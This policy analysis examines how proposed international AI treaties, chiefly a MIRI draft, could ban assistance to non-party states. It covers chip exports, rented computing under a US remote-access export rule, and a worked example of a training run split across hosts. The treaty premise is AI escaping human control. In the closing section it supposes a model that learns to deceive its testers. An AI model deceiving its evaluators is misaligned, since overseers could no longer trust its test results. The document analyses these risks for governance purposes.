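Autonomous weapons do harm when someone uses them, but supporters of several proposed treaties fear that a capable enough AI system could escape human control wherever someone built it. These treaties would therefore stop states from developing certain AI systems at all. Help with development would then matter more than help on a battlefield, and most of it would be ordinary business, such as selling chips, renting out computers and hiring engineers.

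### What the proposals contain on outsiders

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behaviour, use or system. The best-known appeal for such prohibitions is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its signatories include former heads of state and Nobel laureates (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). They want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December, governments were far from such an agreement.

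The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not mention non-parties or help given to them. That omission is understandable in a short appeal that is not a draft treaty, but enforcing red lines against members would achieve little if they could lawfully help a non-party cross them.

Draft treaties go into more detail. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. It drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both ban assistance.

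The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single arithmetic calculations) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Five of the agreement's articles deal with states outside the coalition.

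| Article of the MIRI draft | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Parties assist, or at least do not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent development in non-parties |
| VI | Parties normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties |
| VIII | Parties may not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research |
| X | Parties may help to detect dangerous AI work in non-parties, but have no duty to |
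| XII | Parties may act against any state close to building superintelligence, first with sanctions and as a last resort with sabotage or military strikes |

Scher and colleagues quote the assistance clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and conclude that it would not be enough, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone. They therefore add the duty in Article I. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this duty does not oblige parties themselves to enforce the ban on non-signatories.

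This duty is much stronger than the duty to discourage use in Article 21(2) of the cluster munitions convention. Under the MIRI draft, a party might have to let another member's aircraft cross its airspace to bomb a data centre in a third country, since refusing could "impede" the operation. The party could argue that the strike was not a reasonable measure. Many international lawyers would agree, because the draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that they do not accept.

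Article VIII(4) is the clause closest to a traditional assistance ban. It lists funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. A version of *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same list. Neither version uses the verb "induce", and both ban help to anyone. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country, who operates chips in a third. The list is long so that each of the three states has to stop its own part.

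However, Article VIII(4) covers research but not training runs. To prevent help with training, the draft relies on a ban on chip sales and places inspectors in the data centres of party states. A non-party could still rent computing there, because the inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for banned training. According to the commentary, parties could ban such rentals later if necessary.

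Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China sign a cap on training while some weaker states stay outside. If one of these outsiders gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, Finke thinks a signatory could probably leave by invoking the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke also recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

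An assistance ban in an AI treaty would therefore help keep parties from leaving, which it does not do in the weapons treaties. If one party helped an outsider catch up in AI, every other party could have a reason to leave the agreement. Under the Ottawa convention, an ally that lays mines gives nobody a legal ground for leaving.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes extending non-proliferation from chips to algorithms and training data. If leading laboratories neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders could learn only from openly released work, perhaps several months behind. The paper's closest precedent for controlling a type of software is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list.

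### Eight kinds of help

A party could help an outsider's AI project in at least eight ways. The comparisons in the table are inferences from how states have applied the older treaties and do not appear in the AI drafts.

| Help | Closest case under the weapons treaties | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Exporting chemicals with civilian uses | The buyer can use the same chip for medical research one day and banned training the next |
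| Renting out computing | Lending equipment to an ally | The owner keeps the chips and can cut the customer off at any moment |
| Hosting a non-party's data centre | Foreign stockpile | A stored shell does nothing, but hosted chips may be doing the banned work itself |
| Sending model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Transfer of a weapon | The sender keeps a copy, and nobody can recall the one it sent |
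| Supplying training data | Supplying components | The same text or code can train a permitted model |
| Lending staff | Officers on exchange, military trainers | Engineers take what they have learned to their next job |
| Lending or investing money | Investment in a weapons producer | The company's banned and lawful work may depend on the same computers |
| Sharing safety research | Helping a non-party to clear mines | The methods may also make the banned system more useful |

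The issue of transit also arises with AI, because data travelling between a non-party's data centres may pass through cables in a party's territory. The party would find this data even harder to inspect than an allied ammunition train, since the customer can encrypt it and the network may reroute it within seconds. A treaty could sensibly exempt the mere carriage of data from its ban on assistance.

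Hosting a foreign data centre resembles hosting a foreign weapons stockpile in that the visitor owns the goods and the host supplies land and permission. But a state that stores another's cluster shells can argue that storage is remote from their use. A data centre's electricity and cooling keep the training run going hour by hour, so the host's help is closer to refuelling a bomber than to leasing land for a bunker.

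The definition of transfer in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties requires title and control to pass to someone else, so it fits model weights poorly. A laboratory that copies its weights to a foreign partner gives up neither. If it publishes them, it makes them available to non-parties without choosing a recipient. An AI treaty would need a definition that covers copying and remote access.

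The most important difference from weapons bans is that chips, data, engineers and loans mostly serve purposes that even the strictest draft allows. A state party has almost no legitimate use for a cluster shell, so an officer who sees one on a loading plan knows that something prohibited is going on. A non-party's interest in chips or engineers is little evidence of prohibited work, so an assistance ban for AI has to rely more on what the helper knew or should have checked.

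### The American rule on rented chips

The United States already restricts one of these forms of help, though under its own export law rather than a treaty. For years it limited sales of advanced chips to China, while Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts this history. The gap in the export rules resembles the one that the definition of transfer leaves for transit, since the customer benefits from the chips without the chips changing hands.

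A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) gave its purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A supplier wants to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world.
2. It knows that they will go into a data centre serving companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
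3. The data centre provides those companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Linked data centres count as one.
4. The supplier then needs an American licence.

Twelve million TPP equals about 758 Nvidia H100 chips under the MIRI draft's conversion. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the original sale, even if the chips' current holder took no part in that sale.

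American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a supplier that declines to ask an obvious question may still need a licence. The customer's identity is a simple test. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s is above the threshold whether it is designing medicines or training a frontier model. In this respect the rule works like the chemical weapons treaty's ban on Schedule 2 exports.

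Existing arrangements are harder to deal with. On 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance telling bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activities that otherwise complied with the regulations. Under the November rule, centres already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works because the operators will want more American chips. A treaty party that makes no chips could not threaten data centres abroad in this way, but it could directly regulate those on its own soil.

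American officials have also asked suppliers to check their customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, introduced in January 2026, require an applicant to describe how the recipient will prevent unauthorised remote access and to list intended remote users in certain countries. A year earlier, Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a cloud provider could in some cases have "aided and abetted" an export violation, and that it should ask whether its customer intends to export the model.

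That warning concerned BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster. American law has thus tightened controls on the hardware used to train models while loosening controls on the models themselves. A treaty that did the same would stop a party from hosting an outsider's training run but might let it send the outsider a finished model.

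### A training run that crosses the line in 116 days

The following case is invented, as are the four treaty clauses tested on it below. A treaty bans training runs above 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A non-party trains a model on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the run achieves 40 percent of that speed:

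100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations per second

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A data centre in a party state hosts 20,000 of the chips and links them to the other 80,000 abroad. The figures in the table do not include any slowdown of the run caused by the link.

| Location | Chips | Operations per second | Total after 116 days | Time to reach 10^27 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
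| Non-party | 80,000 | 8 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^26 | 145 days |
| Party | 20,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^26 | 579 days |
| Both together | 100,000 | 10^20 | 10^27 | 116 days |

The treaty does not bind the non-party. If it counts only the operations that take place on each party's territory, the host uses a fifth of its limit and does not break the main ban, so only a ban on assistance would prohibit what the host did.

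Negotiators could close this gap by counting the whole run whenever any part of it takes place in a party state. They probably should, since the rule would be simple and would make hosting a direct breach. It would not cover a party that sold the outsider chips, lent it money or sent it engineers. A much lower limit would also help. The host's share alone would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

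Without the host's chips, the non-party would still have succeeded, but in 145 days instead of 116. Providing a fifth of the chips and saving 29 days should meet the International Law Commission's test of a significant contribution. A host with only 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would save the non-party little more than a day. That looks trivial, but a hundred hosts of that size would provide all the chips for the run.

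Timing is another difficulty. On day 100 the run has used about 8.6 × 10^26 operations, which would still be lawful even for a party. A host could provide its chips until day 115, disconnect them and claim that it had never assisted anything prohibited. Disconnecting them that late would delay the run's crossing of the limit by only about four hours. A workable clause therefore has to forbid help, from the first day, with any run that the customer plans to take over the limit.

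### Four clauses tested on the host

Because the host is a private company, each clause below would need a companion provision like Article 9 of the cluster munitions convention. The table shows whether each clause would make the company's conduct a breach that the state party has to stop.

| Clause | The host knows about the run | The host never asked | The host asked, and the customer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
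| Bare assistance ban | Breach | No breach, unless it ignored credible evidence | No breach |
| Article 21-style permission, permissive reading | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Article 21-style permission, Ireland's approach | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Fixed trade rule | Breach | Breach | Breach, even if the lie was convincing |
| Knowledge test with a duty to check | Breach | Breach | No breach, if the checks were adequate |

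A bare ban would apply the Ottawa wording to training runs above the limit. It has the widest reach, since it also covers a bank that knowingly finances the run and a laboratory that lends engineers to it. But it gives hosts a reason not to ask how their chips will be used. A company can rent out 20,000 chips for "data processing" and later say truthfully that it was never told about any training.

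As written, the bare ban stops very little lawful business, but a cautious company, unsure how a court would interpret "assist", might turn away every customer from the non-party, including those who want to run a hospital's records system. States with large data centre industries and allies outside the treaty would want to know what the ban covers before signing. If negotiators didn't tell them, they would probably issue conflicting declarations, as governments did under the Ottawa convention.

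The second clause adds a permission modelled on Article 21. Parties could cooperate on technology with non-parties that "might" exceed the limit, as long as the parties did not train a model above it themselves. This clause would interfere least with legitimate trade and would appeal most to close allies of an AI power outside the treaty. On the permissive reading, it would also let the host continue even if it knew that the non-party would exceed the limit.

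The loophole is much larger than in the cluster munitions convention, where the ally still has to own the bombs and drop them. Here, five parties could each host 20,000 chips for the same non-party, which would need no chips at home. Each host would use only a fifth of its limit, yet the banned run would happen entirely in states that had renounced it. Governments worried about rivals would have little reason to join such a treaty, or to stay in it once the run became known. Ireland's approach would prevent this wherever the hosts knew the purpose, but states that wanted the permission would presumably argue for the broader reading, as Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan do today.

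Fixed trade rules avoid the argument about knowledge. The clause would forbid parties to sell chips to non-parties, as the chemical weapons treaty does for its listed chemicals, or to rent customers from those states more than a set amount of computing power. At 16-bit precision, which the MIRI draft uses for its conversion, the chips in the example would each have a TPP of 40,000. The host's 20,000 chips would total 800 million, about 67 times the American threshold. An official could establish the breach from a customer list and an inventory, without evidence of the customer's plans.

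How much the ban affects harmless users depends on the threshold. The American threshold equals 300 of these chips, which would need about 106 years to perform 10^27 operations. Applied to this treaty, it would shut out weather forecasters and drug companies that could not possibly perform that many. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, the same 300 chips would need only 39 days, so a threshold of that size would make sense there. Negotiators would have to set the trade threshold and the training limit together, and lower both as better algorithms reduce the number of operations developers need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year.

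Trade rules also have gaps. A customer can hide its parent company by ordering through a firm registered in a party state. It can also split its order among providers, unless the rule counts linked centres as one, as the American rule does. The rule would not cover engineers, and like the Schedule 2 ban, it would stop applying to a government that joined the treaty and then cheated.

Researchers at MIRI expect restrictions on chips to draw states into the treaty, because only members could buy and make them. This could be a stronger incentive than the chemical weapons treaty offers, since a modern economy needs computing more than it needs chemicals such as flame retardants. Its strength depends on which states stay out. If the United States and China both join, as Scher and colleagues and Finke assume, the remaining states would have few other suppliers. If either stays out, it could supply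 friendly states, and the parties' data centres would lose customers while the training went ahead elsewhere. Smaller states might therefore reasonably wait to see what the two powers do.

The fourth clause would forbid a party to give help that it knows, or would know after proper checks, is going to a banned run. It would also make the checks compulsory. A provider renting out more than, say, 1,000 chips would have to identify the customer and its owners, ask about the purpose and about links to other data centres, keep records, and suspend the service if the answers did not match what it observed.

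Providers can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training required much higher bandwidth between chips than running a finished model did. In the example, a provider that sees 20,000 chips working steadily for weeks while exchanging large volumes of data with a site abroad should ask questions, however the work is described in the contract. Providers could no longer rely on the Miesau defence, that nobody knew what was in the shipments, because failing to look would itself be a breach.

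This clause wrongly stops fewer customers than a fixed rule, but it delays many and forces them to disclose commercial secrets. A determined liar can still pass. So can a customer that takes 900 chips from each of 20 providers, unless the providers or their governments share information. Governments without expert regulators would struggle to apply the clause, and some might join and then do nothing. But for a state with capable regulators and an ally outside the treaty, it is probably the easiest of the effective clauses to accept, because ordinary cooperation can continue and the state's companies can find out in advance what they have to do.

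The fourth clause suits rented computing best. A fixed rule suits bulk chip exports, because the seller can no longer monitor the chips once they leave. One treaty can contain both, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention pairs its assistance ban with export rules. An Article 21-style permission fits the example worst, unless its text expressly keeps the ban on deliberate help.

### Sharing safety research

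Safety research covers methods for making AI systems do what people intend, testing whether they have dangerous abilities, and finding out how they reach their decisions. A party might want to share this research with a non-party while refusing to supply it with chips or money.

The argument for sharing starts from the treaty's premise that a superintelligence would endanger everyone if it escaped control. If so, making a non-party's system safer also protects the parties. They have no comparable stake in an ally's cluster bombs, which fall on other people. Since the treaty cannot stop the non-party from training its model, withholding a test that might reveal the danger would only leave everyone less informed.

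Parties also need the research themselves. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their restrictions only after researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI. Finke suggests that a council of experts might approve a relaxation of the limits. Both become harder if scientists inside and outside the treaty cannot check each other's work. The MIRI draft allows for some of this by letting its technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, but that provision covers work within the treaty, not help to outsiders.

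However, safety methods often make a system more useful. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as a way to make them follow people's wishes, and it became one of the techniques behind commercial chatbots. If a non-party's model fails as a product because it does not follow instructions, researchers from a party who fix that problem have helped to complete the banned system, whatever they intended. The MIRI draft would prohibit some of this work, because it restricts improvements in training methods that would significantly increase a general model's abilities, and its list of forbidden help includes teaching and publishing.

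Safety help can also encourage a project that would otherwise have stopped. If a government hesitates to continue training a model that behaves alarmingly, a visiting team that promises to fix the behaviour removes the reason to hesitate. Similarly, weapons law allows a party to help a non-party clear mines, but a party that made mines safer for the non-party's engineers to lay would be helping to lay them.

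Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of help. On day 60 of the invented run, with a little over half of the operations complete, a party's scientists might discover that the model has learned to deceive its testers. Warning the non-party and giving it the test that exposed the deception should both be lawful, because neither makes the model more capable. Sending engineers to adjust the training so that the run can continue is assistance under any sensible reading, even if safety is their only motive. A treaty could therefore explicitly exempt warnings, test results and methods of detecting danger, but still forbid hands-on work on a banned run.

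Tools for examining a model's inner workings fall between these cases, since a developer may use the findings either to stop a run or to improve the model. The MIRI draft would give such decisions to a research division that sorts restricted work into controlled and prohibited categories, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. Case-by-case review is reasonable for tools but would be dangerous for warnings, because the non-party would complete another quarter of its run if officials took a month to clear one.
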